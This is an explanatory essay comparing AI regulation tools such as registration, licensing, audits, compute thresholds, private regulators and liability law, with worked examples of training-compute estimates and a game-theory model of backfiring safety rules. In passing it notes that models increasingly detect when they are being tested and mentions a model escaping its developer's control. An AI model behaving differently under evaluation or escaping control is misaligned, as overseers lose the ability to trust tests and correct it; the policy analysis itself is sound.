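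Under a proposed registration system for AI models, developers would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. Buyers would therefore help enforce the rule, including against foreign developers who want to sell in the country. If the government learned of a serious danger, it could quickly stop a model's legal sales by suspending its registration.

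Suspension would be less effective against a model that anyone can download. A company with its own copy doesn't need to buy anything, and Hadfield leaves open whether it should have to check the register before using the model internally. The register would also make models safer only if officials used what they learned from it.

### Licensing

Some proposals would require a company to get a government licence before it releases a model. Others would also require one before it trains the model, because a dangerous model could leak or be stolen before its release.

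The regulator has to decide what counts as safe enough. Medicines regulators can do this partly because a drug has a stated use. Guha and colleagues think it is much harder to write a standard for an AI model without knowing how people will use the model.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why general-purpose AI can be harder to evaluate than software built for one task. If a bank uses software to predict whether borrowers will repay, an evaluator can set aside some past loans, test the software on them, and count the mistakes. The test has a clear target, it covers the kind of case the software will handle, and another evaluator can repeat it. A general-purpose model might write both children's stories and legal documents. Its scores on standard tests may not reveal much about how well it does either, and its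 behaviour can change when a customer trains it further or words a request differently.

Their criticism applies best to a general certificate of safety. A regulator worried about biological weapons can test something narrower, such as whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Finding that it does would be a reason to delay release, but finding no such help would be weaker evidence, because the testers might have missed a way to get dangerous help out of the model. Hadfield describes current red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as largely improvised and constantly changing. The technical doubt about licensing therefore mostly still holds, though it is weaker for a licence that covers a few named dangers.

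Staffing is also a problem, since fewer than 1% of people who finished a doctorate in AI in 2022 went into public service. A new American AI regulator would have to work with, or take powers from, at least eight agencies that already deal with AI in areas such as housing, medical devices and cars. Demanding licensing rules may also favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork.

One proposed fix is for governments to supervise AI companies as they do banks, with examiners who stay in regular contact and can demand changes before a problem becomes public. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, prefers this to a formal safety test before release because he thinks such tests cannot keep up with the range of risks or the speed of development. But he points out that banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company that disliked its supervisor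 could move abroad or publish its model. The threat to move is less convincing if the company still wants American customers, since a rule like Hadfield's would still apply to it in that market.

### Auditing

In an audit, someone checks an AI system against a standard. New York's hiring law showed that compliance can suffer when employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. Even with full compliance, an auditor has to know what to measure, and reasonable measures can conflict.

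Suppose a lender's software flags applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In each group, the software catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

In group A, the software flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. In group B, it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly. A fifth of the flags are wrong in both groups. But the wrongly flagged people are 20% of the 50 in group A who would have repaid, and only 5% of the 80 in group B, so a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged by mistake. The software could pass or fail an audit depending on which measure the law used. Guha and colleagues warn governments not to assume that private bodies can settle such choices as purely technical matters.

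Government capacity to audit AI has improved since they wrote that no agency was well placed to do it. Several countries now have institutes that study the risks of advanced models, and Koonin describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators. The framework is voluntary, and the order specifies that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. So the US government now has people who can examine a model, but under this order they need the developer's cooperation.

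AI developers also hire outside testers, but the old problem of independence remains, because a tester who wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client. Hadfield explains that testers who can only send questions to a model cannot see which filters affect its answers, and may not know whether the company changes the model after the test. A better audit law would give auditors access to the company's internal records and have the government check the auditors, but the government would then need some of the expertise that outside auditors were supposed to provide.

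### How compute thresholds work

A compute threshold avoids measuring danger by counting something easier, the arithmetic operations in a model's training. The EU's AI Act imposes its extra duties above 10^25 operations. The usual estimate of the total for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the model, for a total of about six.

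The following models are invented, but their sizes are realistic.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| B | 100 billion | 18 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| C, a small model trained on the answers of a much larger one | 10 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | No |

Models A and B would probably behave almost identically, but the extra duties apply only to B. Every numerical cutoff, including a speed limit, has this problem, and it is not a strong reason to abandon a cutoff.

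Model C is more worrying. Distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers, can pass on some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. Model C's training used less than a tenth of the threshold amount of computation, but the model might have gained dangerous abilities from one far above the threshold. A rule could also count the larger model's computation, but the regulator would then have to know where the training text came from.

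The training total also excludes computation at run time. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they write more. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from model A would take about 2 × 10^17 operations. A user could pay for a hundred times as much reasoning without adding to the training total.

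Better training methods further weaken the link between computation and ability. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A dangerous ability that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24 in three. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would then cover more and more harmless models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds catch some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. Their example of a harmless system is a climate model, which can also need a lot of computation. A rule based on computation alone could wrongly cover such a model. But the EU's duties apply to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as able to do a wide range of distinct tasks, so a climate model should escape them.

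Companies can also design their products to fall just outside the rules. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that it could still sell there. Wang and colleagues describe another case in European farming, where EU rules on genetically modified crops covered those made by one technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting plants may be at least as risky as those the rules covered.

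### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that computation is only a rough guide to danger. They value thresholds because developers can estimate computation before training begins, regulators can check it fairly easily, and small developers know they are exempt. A regulator able to examine only ten models a year would do better to start with the ten that took the most computation than with ten picked at random from Hugging Face.

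This defence is fairly convincing if the largest models are usually the first to show a new danger. A distilled copy such as model C can only come after the model it learned from. A regulator that has tested the larger model therefore has some warning of what the copy might do, even though the copy falls below the line.

A threshold that is accurate enough for deciding which models must be tested may be far too crude for deciding which to ban. If developers only have to run some tests and report the results, including a harmless model wastes a few weeks of work. Banning that model could deprive people of a useful product.

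Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical features such as computation only if three conditions hold. Rules about the use of AI must be impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of a technical rule must outweigh its harms. They think catastrophic risk may meet the first condition, because courts cannot remedy an irreversible disaster.

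### Restriction or resilience?

Several of these instruments can end with the government keeping a dangerous model away from the public. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argued in 2026 that this would buy a few months at a high price. They make the case in AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

They give three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

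- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention doesn't need all three to count, but the more it has, the stronger the justification they ask for. They consider it fairly mild to test models before release under a voluntary agreement, and they consider restrictions on chip exports modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models anyone could publish would be much more extreme.

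They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of these weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are public, rival states can match the best models within months, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind.

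A government that wanted to delay the spread of dangerous abilities for longer would have to restrict downloadable models, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps what researchers could publish. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demands for such restrictions to grow as AI improves, and they ask people who favour restrictions to say where they would stop. They would rather work on resilience, because they expect dangerous abilities to become widely available anyway.

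For biological weapons, resilience could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling access to hazardous materials. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker still has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen, test it and release it, and that physical barriers probably remain even if a chatbot explains the biology. But they warn that AI could find ways to use uncontrolled ingredients, or speed up the work so much that the physical barriers matter less. Governments would have to keep checking whether the defences still work.

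The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the essay replies, agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been ordinary so far but thinks its dangers are unusual. AI can develop abilities that its developers did not expect, and Thompson believes this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. If he is right, a new danger could spread before anyone has built a defence.

This is a good reason to examine a model before release. It is less clearly a reason for long restrictions, because rules aimed at known dangers can miss unknown ones, just as defences can. Some defences also help against surprises. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better prepared for any cyberattack, including one nobody has thought of.

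A delay of a few months may also help a lot. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a three-month delay could let companies fix many of them before criminals get a similar model. Three months would do much less to prepare a country for a new pathogen, since expanding vaccine production takes longer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release can give defenders time, so part of the disagreement is about how long to wait and who should bear the burden.

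Their preferred policy, resilience, also depends on governments doing difficult things well. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, and blame this partly on "sclerosis in the federal government". It would be the nirvana fallacy to compare restrictions as real governments would apply them with resilience as an ideal government would build it. A legislature that will not pay for better defences might still be able to pass a rule that covers five companies.

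Resilience also fits some risks better than others. AI as Normal Technology argues for resilience against misuse, where defenders can prepare for attackers. Resilience applies less well to a model that escapes its developer's control before release.

### Can anyone check?

Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, reaches a similar conclusion from international politics. He accepts that a government can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but he doubts that governments can control the development of more capable AI around the world, for three reasons.

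The first problem is verification. For nuclear weapons, inspectors can look for enrichment plants, count nuclear material and detect explosions. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that make DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI is even harder to verify. From outside, a data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

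The second is self-interest. Koonin argues that countries keep agreements while doing so requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires more. He cites climate agreements, whose costs are immediate and fall on identifiable groups, while the benefits are delayed and shared by everyone. An agreement to limit AI would be harder to keep, because a country that obeyed it while its rivals cheated could lose military power as well as money. Open democracies would probably comply publicly, but secretive governments might not.

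His third reason is that AI has too many benefits. Few people lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and teachers might all oppose limiting AI that could help them.

The argument about verification is strongest for models that are cheap to train. Koonin writes that a determined person needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", and gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. But Hadfield writes that training at the frontier costs tens of millions of dollars, and that university researchers cannot afford to reproduce the largest models. Wang and colleagues stress that few companies provide the largest models. Governments may therefore be able to keep track of the newest models for a while, even if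 they cannot stop other people from catching up.

The argument about self-interest is a strong objection to a treaty that would slow everyone down, but a much weaker one to rules that a country would want anyway. A government has its own reasons to stop a domestic company from releasing a model that could shut down the country's power grid, whatever rival countries do. Koonin says that regulation which slows only Western companies is "strategic abdication", but some rules, such as a duty to keep records, might slow them very little.

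Koonin wants AI companies to document their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to let a government body see the records. He also supports spending on defences, research into how models work, and narrow international agreements on matters such as AI-designed weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems. He worries that even record-keeping could turn into "compliance theater" (see the next section). His argument leaves governments plenty to do, but it counts against any instrument that works only if the whole world adopts it.

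### Licensed private regulators

Governments find it hard to write technical rules for AI and often leave the details to industry. Hadfield objects that this lets companies decide how much risk the public should accept. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which governments would choose the goals and licensed private regulators would work out how to meet them.

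For example, a government might require that a model not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. It would license several private regulators to design tests and requirements that achieve this, and each AI developer would have to choose one regulator and follow its rules. The government would check whether each regulator's methods worked and take away the licence of any that failed.

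A private regulator could reduce the mismatch between regulation and AI by paying for scarce experts and changing its tests when models change, without waiting for a new law. The elected government would still decide what level of risk is acceptable, including which measure of bias to use when measures conflict.

The obvious objection to letting developers choose their own private regulator is that they would choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The threat of losing its licence should discourage a regulator from becoming too lenient, but only if the government notices when that happens.

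How easily a government could tell that a private regulator was failing depends on the harm. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars that covers 100 million miles should have fewer than 100, and officials can count them. But a regulator responsible for preventing biological attacks might go ten years without one whether its tests were excellent or useless. The government would have to judge the tests themselves, which takes the expertise it hoped the regulator would supply.

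The market for regulating frontier models might also be too small. If only five or six companies build them, a private regulator could get most of its income from one customer and be afraid to lose that customer. A private regulator of hiring software would have thousands of possible customers, so it would depend less on any one of them.

A government could test the private regulators by giving each of them a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing which ones found that ability. That would be better than waiting for an attack. But somebody in the government would have to be able to build the model, or at least recognise the danger in it, and keep doing so as the technology changed.

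## How a safety rule can make AI less safe

A rule written to prevent a serious risk can still make AI more dangerous, because companies and researchers change what they do in response. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn describes four ways this might happen, each as a very short story. 1a3orn doesn't expect all four to come true, since some exclude each other. For example, a government that shuts down the leading AI companies cannot also give them a monopoly. But if heavy regulation passes, 1a3orn strongly expects more than one of these patterns to appear.

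### Safety staff doing compliance work

In the first story, a researcher named Alice has to fix a model's trouble with facial tattoos instead of studying abilities that worry her. Her manager tells her that getting models approved is part of the safety team's job, even though everyone at the company knows the regulations are out of date.

This makes AI less safe only if the required work does little good and the company moves people off better work to do it instead of hiring. We can't tell from the story whether Alice's work was better. She had spent two months on it, and a colleague had spent one, without finding anything dangerous. A manager might have stopped her even without a regulator.

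1a3orn thinks real cases would be far more common than the story suggests and only slightly harder to spot. One reason is the record of institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Another is that nearly every AI safety theorist has a different theory, so most would see the work required by any particular law as a distraction.

The number of laws that could have this effect is growing quickly. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150. But the bills range from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and a deepfake law would probably make work for a social network's lawyers rather than for people who test models for dangerous abilities. Staff records from before and after a law took effect would be much better evidence than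 a count of laws. They might even show the opposite effect, because a legal duty to test could persuade a company to enlarge its safety team.

### Who gets permission

In the second story, two researchers want to run a harmless interpretability experiment, a study of what happens inside a model. A regulator that controls access to large amounts of computing power refuses them again without explanation. It approves huge requests from the big AI companies and from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which have long relationships with the government and whose requests fit the official forms. 1a3orn argues that because agencies follow procedures, one that Congress created to prevent extinction may still obstruct research that would help. The essay compares this with American environmental review, where exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable energy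 projects.

The problem arises only if researchers need permission to run their experiments. A compute threshold like the EU's would not affect most experiments on existing models, but broader rationing of computing power would. The problem also arises only if the small groups that officials turn away are doing safety research that the large companies would not do themselves.

According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the US government required Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, presumably including American safety researchers. Nationality is a familiar category for governments but a crude guide to who will misuse a model. The episode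 is therefore some evidence that officials regulate through categories they already know, though it is poor evidence that they favour companies they already know, because Anthropic is one of the best-known in the field.

### Development moves abroad

The third story begins with a hit film in which AI kills everyone on Earth. The frightened American public demands action, and the government closes the leading AI companies and bans anyone from linking more than a handful of advanced chips. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, which the US cannot pressure because it needs their help against China. Within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that AI research is more spread out and takes place in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did on small systems in the meantime turns out to be nearly useless. 1a3orn thinks these exact events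 are unlikely but that something similar could happen if fear drives policy.

For a delay to make AI less safe, the law causing it would have to be very strict, other countries would have to be able to carry on without American companies, and the extra time would have to be wasted. If even some of the research on small systems applied to larger ones, up to four extra years might be worth having, even with less careful developers building the larger systems afterward.

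Events in 2026 make it more plausible that other countries could continue developing advanced AI under an American ban. A few weeks after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published its weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. Moonshot must have begun work on the model before the American restriction, so this was not a case of development moving abroad in response. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI through export controls. If that is right, an American ban would leave capable developers in other countries, though many of them would have been there without the ban.

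People also use the fear of foreign rivals to argue against much milder rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight so that it can dominate AI. He thinks the dangers to national security call for stronger regulation. An opinion column in Business Standard, *The canary in the AI coal mine*, questions whether the race can be won at all, since China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs. If that continues, slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy, but a total ban lasting several years might give them time to make the breakthroughs themselves.

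### Licences and concentrated power

In the fourth story, a law requires a licence to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation. Useful open-source models disappear and everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies, whose profits double. Eventually three companies make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* likewise warns that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways".

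The licence matters much less if small developers would have lost anyway because they could not afford the computing power. The argument also holds only if concentration makes a catastrophe more likely. Some people who fear a race to build powerful AI think the opposite, because a few companies could more easily agree to slow down. 1a3orn mocks this idea, and one character remarks that coordination is "always easier if only a few people have power". Both sides could be partly right, since having fewer companies might mean fewer accidents caused by haste but more danger that one of them would abuse its position.

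The leading AI companies have sometimes asked for licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favoured tests before release and some kind of licensing and registration for AI systems beyond a certain capability, according to Fortune (2024).

By 2026 the companies' positions were harder to classify. That July, the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Masnick (2026) reports that most of the AI industry opposed the idea in an open letter organised by Nvidia. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so a few days later. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, had still not signed in late July. It says it opposes a ban, but Masnick thinks it wants to ban everything that makes such models good.

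The companies with the most to gain from limits on open models were the slowest to oppose them, which roughly fits the story. But Nvidia has interests too, since people who run open models need chips. None of this shows what a licence would do to the market.

### The comparison with flying

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the first two problems, and maybe the fourth, exist to some degree in aircraft manufacturing, but guessed that substantial regulation still makes flying safer. The commenter asked whether AI differs from flight in a relevant way.

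1a3orn replied that people disagree much more about what makes AI safe than about what makes a flight safe. Some expect language models to stop improving and become a harmless subject for research, while others expect them to kill everyone. 1a3orn thinks this disagreement makes a law likely to reflect the views of whoever happened to win a political fight, or to preserve ideas that everyone rejects two years later. The law might also become a jumble of rules that suits a few established companies.

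If experts disagree about how to make a model safe, a law that prescribes one method is risky. A law that makes companies report serious accidents is less risky, because the reports would be useful under most theories. The same disagreement should also make people less confident that regulation will increase the risk of extinction. 1a3orn wrote the stories for readers who had seen many about AI going wrong and hardly any about AI policy going wrong, and said they were not a complete case against regulation.

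In a comment on a similar essay, *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that it did not engage with the case for regulation to prevent extinction. He wrote that people who want such regulation know that rules often misfire, but they think a world without rules is in even more danger.

### Why a weak standard can lower safety

A rule can backfire even when officials are competent and the industry has no influence over them. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) shows this with game theory, the mathematics of how people act when each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

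In the game, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one firm, both or neither. The developer then decides how much safety and performance to build in. The downstream firm sees the result and can add more of either. Buyers pay more for a safer or better-performing product, and the firms split the revenue. Each firm's profit is its share minus the cost of its own contribution. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

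An earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, includes a simpler game in which the firms choose only safety. If the developer contributes x and the downstream firm contributes y, their profits are:

developer's profit = δ × r × (x + y) − c₀ × x²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ) × r × (x + y) − c₁ × y²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. Because the contributions are squared, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

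Suppose each of two firms earns 2 for every unit of total safety and pays the square of its own contribution (r = 4, δ = ½, and both costs are 1). Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 1 unit each. Total safety is then 2, and each firm makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to bring the product's safety up to 1.8 before selling it, which is less than the 2 it already reaches. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the downstream firm to supply all 1.8. The downstream firm will do it, because a profit of 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36 is better than the zero it would get by withdrawing. The developer earns 3.6 instead of 3, and total safety falls to 1.8.

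The developer could not have done this without the rule. The downstream firm would have supplied only 1 unit, and the developer would have earned 2.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Downstream firm supplies | Total safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Downstream firm must bring the product to 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must supply 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
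| Each firm must supply 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A developer that contributes nothing earns twice the required level, so it prefers to contribute nothing only if that level is above 1.5. If the level is above 2, the product has to be safer than it was without the rule. The rule therefore backfires only when the required level is between 1.5 and 2, and it reduces safety by at most a quarter. This range widens when the developer takes more of the revenue, and would begin at about 1.26 if the developer's share were three-quarters.

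If each firm has to supply 1.2, the product is safer and both firms earn more than without regulation. A promise to supply 1.2 would not be enough, because once the developer had done so, the downstream firm could go back to 1 and earn 3.4, leaving the developer with 2.96. The developer would expect this, so it would supply only 1 as well. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device, because each firm can invest knowing that the other must do so too. In the 2025 version, they suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

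A weak rule can also backfire in the full game, which includes both safety and performance. The researchers prove that some weak rule backfires whenever costs have this squared form and the firms would have invested in both without regulation. They also solved 49,686 versions of one simple game, varying the rules and how the firms shared revenue. A narrow range of rules backfired, with modest effects on safety, while a wider range left both firms better off. A rule that covered only the developer never backfired.

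These results show that a rule can backfire, but they don't show that any existing law has. New York City's hiring law resembles a rule that might backfire, because it covers employers but not software developers. However, it sets no minimum level of fairness, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for both model developers and the companies that build applications, which is closer to what Laufer recommends in Fast Company Middle East. That doesn't mean the requirements are strong enough.

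### Harms that buyers do not pay to avoid

The game assumes that buyers will pay for safety. That is reasonable for a hospital buying software to summarise patients' notes, because the hospital would suffer if the summaries were wrong. It is much less reasonable for catastrophic risk. If a chatbot helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would never have bought anything from its developer.

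Suppose buyers pay for performance but not for protection against a pandemic. Without regulation, neither firm would spend anything on that protection unless it also improved performance. A rule could not lower safety below zero, so it could not backfire as it does in the game. But the firms would not gain from the rule either. They would have good reason to oppose it, and companies' requests for regulation would be a poor guide to which rules were needed.

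Real developers do some work on catastrophic risk anyway, perhaps because they believe in it or fear lawsuits. They might still cut back if they thought a downstream firm had become responsible. How much they cut back would depend on motives that are not in the game.

The game also assumes that the downstream firm can make up for any safety the developer leaves out. Laufer acknowledges in the same article that a company adapting a model cannot easily find weaknesses it inherited from the developer. Some catastrophic risks may not involve a downstream firm. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had switched off many of its models' normal safeguards to measure their hacking abilities, according to Business Standard. A rule for companies that build applications would not have covered that test.

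Two more assumptions matter for any kind of harm. The first is that the regulator can measure safety and punish firms that fall short, which is difficult for general-purpose AI. The second is that there is only one developer, so the downstream firm cannot switch to a more careful one. Competition between developers might discourage them from cutting back on safety if downstream firms could tell whose model was safer.

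### Do weak rules still help?

People debating AI laws often use "weak" more loosely, to mean light requirements that probably wouldn't prevent a catastrophe on their own. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) considers such rules from the position of someone who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until it can be proven safe. He thinks they have little direct effect on the risk of extinction, though a mandatory test might occasionally catch something terrible.

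He puts more weight on indirect effects. A government that may later want to stop dangerous projects first needs some monitoring to know who is able to run them. Published test results and whistleblower protections could reveal a frightening incident while there is still time to act on it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a partial test of this. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, and recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. But OpenAI also disclosed it publicly, so officials would have heard about it without a reporting law. Such a law would matter more for an incident that a company wanted to hide.

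MichaelDickens is less sure that weak rules lead to strong ones. He found cases where strong rules followed weak ones and cases where they didn't. He also cites a 1983 review of research on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite. After passing a weak rule, politicians might decide that they had dealt with AI and could move on. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) go further in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, arguing that weak regulation is as bad as none.

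Some light duties could also backfire. Most leading AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. MichaelDickens worries that if a law made companies follow their frameworks, they might write ones that commit them to less. Compulsory tests give developers a target to optimise for, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

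Campaigning for weak rules also takes time that people could spend campaigning for strong ones. MichaelDickens thinks that supporting a weak rule sometimes takes almost nothing away from work on strong ones. For example, someone could publicly support California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, two state measures on frontier AI, without hurting a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. He concludes that weak rules are good and strong rules are much better. But he is sympathetic to people who think the weak ones matter more for now, and he calls the arguments for his view "far from definitive".

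## Regulating early or waiting for evidence

A rule can also be misdirected because of its timing. A government that regulates a new technology early has to guess what harm the technology will do. It will know more if it waits, but by then people may depend on the technology too much to change it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, quotes him on the blog Technology Liberation Front: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

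Suppose a few thousand people use a new companion chatbot that remembers everything they tell it. A government could easily make the company limit the chatbot's memory, but nobody knows yet whether the memory does any harm. Five years later, researchers find that the memory makes some users dangerously dependent on the chatbot. By then 50 million people think of it as a friend, and a law that erased its memories would be very unpopular.

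Thierer thinks many scholars of technology treat the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to regulate early. It is just as much a reason to wait, since it starts from the claim that nobody can foresee a technology's effects. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more than they engage with Collingridge's work.

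The dilemma may also be less strict than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Not all of these decline as a technology spreads. Political support for limiting the chatbot might rise after reports of harm, and a government can hire engineers long before it knows exactly what they will need to inspect.

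### Why rules fall behind

Even officials who could foresee a technology's effects would need time to write rules. Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which is called the pacing problem. The writer Larry Downes thought this was unavoidable because technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every six months, it would increase 16-fold in the two years it might take to draft and pass a law.

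Ossification makes the problem worse by slowing the revision of existing rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson draws on Thomas McGarity's 1992 account of ossification in American agencies. An agency that wants to change a rule may have to analyse the costs and benefits, take public comments, satisfy reviewers elsewhere in the government and prepare for lawsuits. Many agencies issue guidance instead of formal rules, which is quicker but less accountable to the public. Scholars have argued about how severe ossification is, and Richard Pierce's 2012 article defended the idea in reply to a paper that had tested it.

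Together, these three problems can misdirect a government no matter when it acts. Suppose a legislature fears fake news and passes an early law requiring labels on AI-written text. Three years later, the main danger comes from AI agents that break into computers, but the officials who could be working on that are still enforcing the labeling law, which would take years to change.

Suppose instead that the legislature waits until agents have done serious damage. By then banks and hospitals rely on them, so the law it passes exempts every system already in use. The law is aimed at the right problem, but the exemption makes it an ineffective way to address it.

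These stories explain how misdirection could happen early or late, but not how often it does. A legislature might guess correctly, or impose a requirement that stays useful as the technology changes, such as reporting serious accidents.

### Relying on laws that already exist

Dickinson thinks legislatures should usually leave new technology to general laws, such as those on fraud, negligence and contract, which courts can apply to new facts. In one of his examples, ChatGPT falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. No human wrote the claim, but liability for defamation depends on publishing a false statement through some fault, whoever or whatever composed it. An American court applied the same principle to a phone company that misprinted a repair shop's slogan in its directory. An AI company could therefore be liable if a defective design produced the falsehood,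 or if the company kept publishing it after learning it was false.

Physical injuries are harder because it might be impossible to trace a mistake to a particular decision by a product's makers, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. Dickinson admits that this strains negligence law, which requires proof of fault. But he thinks courts could make the manufacturer pay without that proof, or presume carelessness unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. In litigation over Toyotas that suddenly accelerated, a court let the case proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the faulty code.

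A general law is less likely to go out of date because it does not depend on a description of the technology. But the US anti-hacking law of 1986 was so broad that, once computers were common, it arguably made it a crime for employees to break their employer's computer rules. The Supreme Court fixed the problem, as Dickinson would hope, by rejecting that reading in 2021, 35 years after the law was passed.

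Relying on lawsuits works best when a victim can identify a company that is able to pay, but it is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Victims who are killed cannot recover anything. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a twentieth of their losses, and the company would have had too little financial reason to prevent the damage.

Dickinson wants legal restrictions to come after harm, but in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, he and Frazier (2025) accept targeted, temporary statutes where new and systemic risks leave gaps in the general law. The risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control would be a strong candidate for such a statute. Dickinson's disagreement with people who want rules on frontier models is therefore partly about how likely such risks are.

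### What waiting is worth

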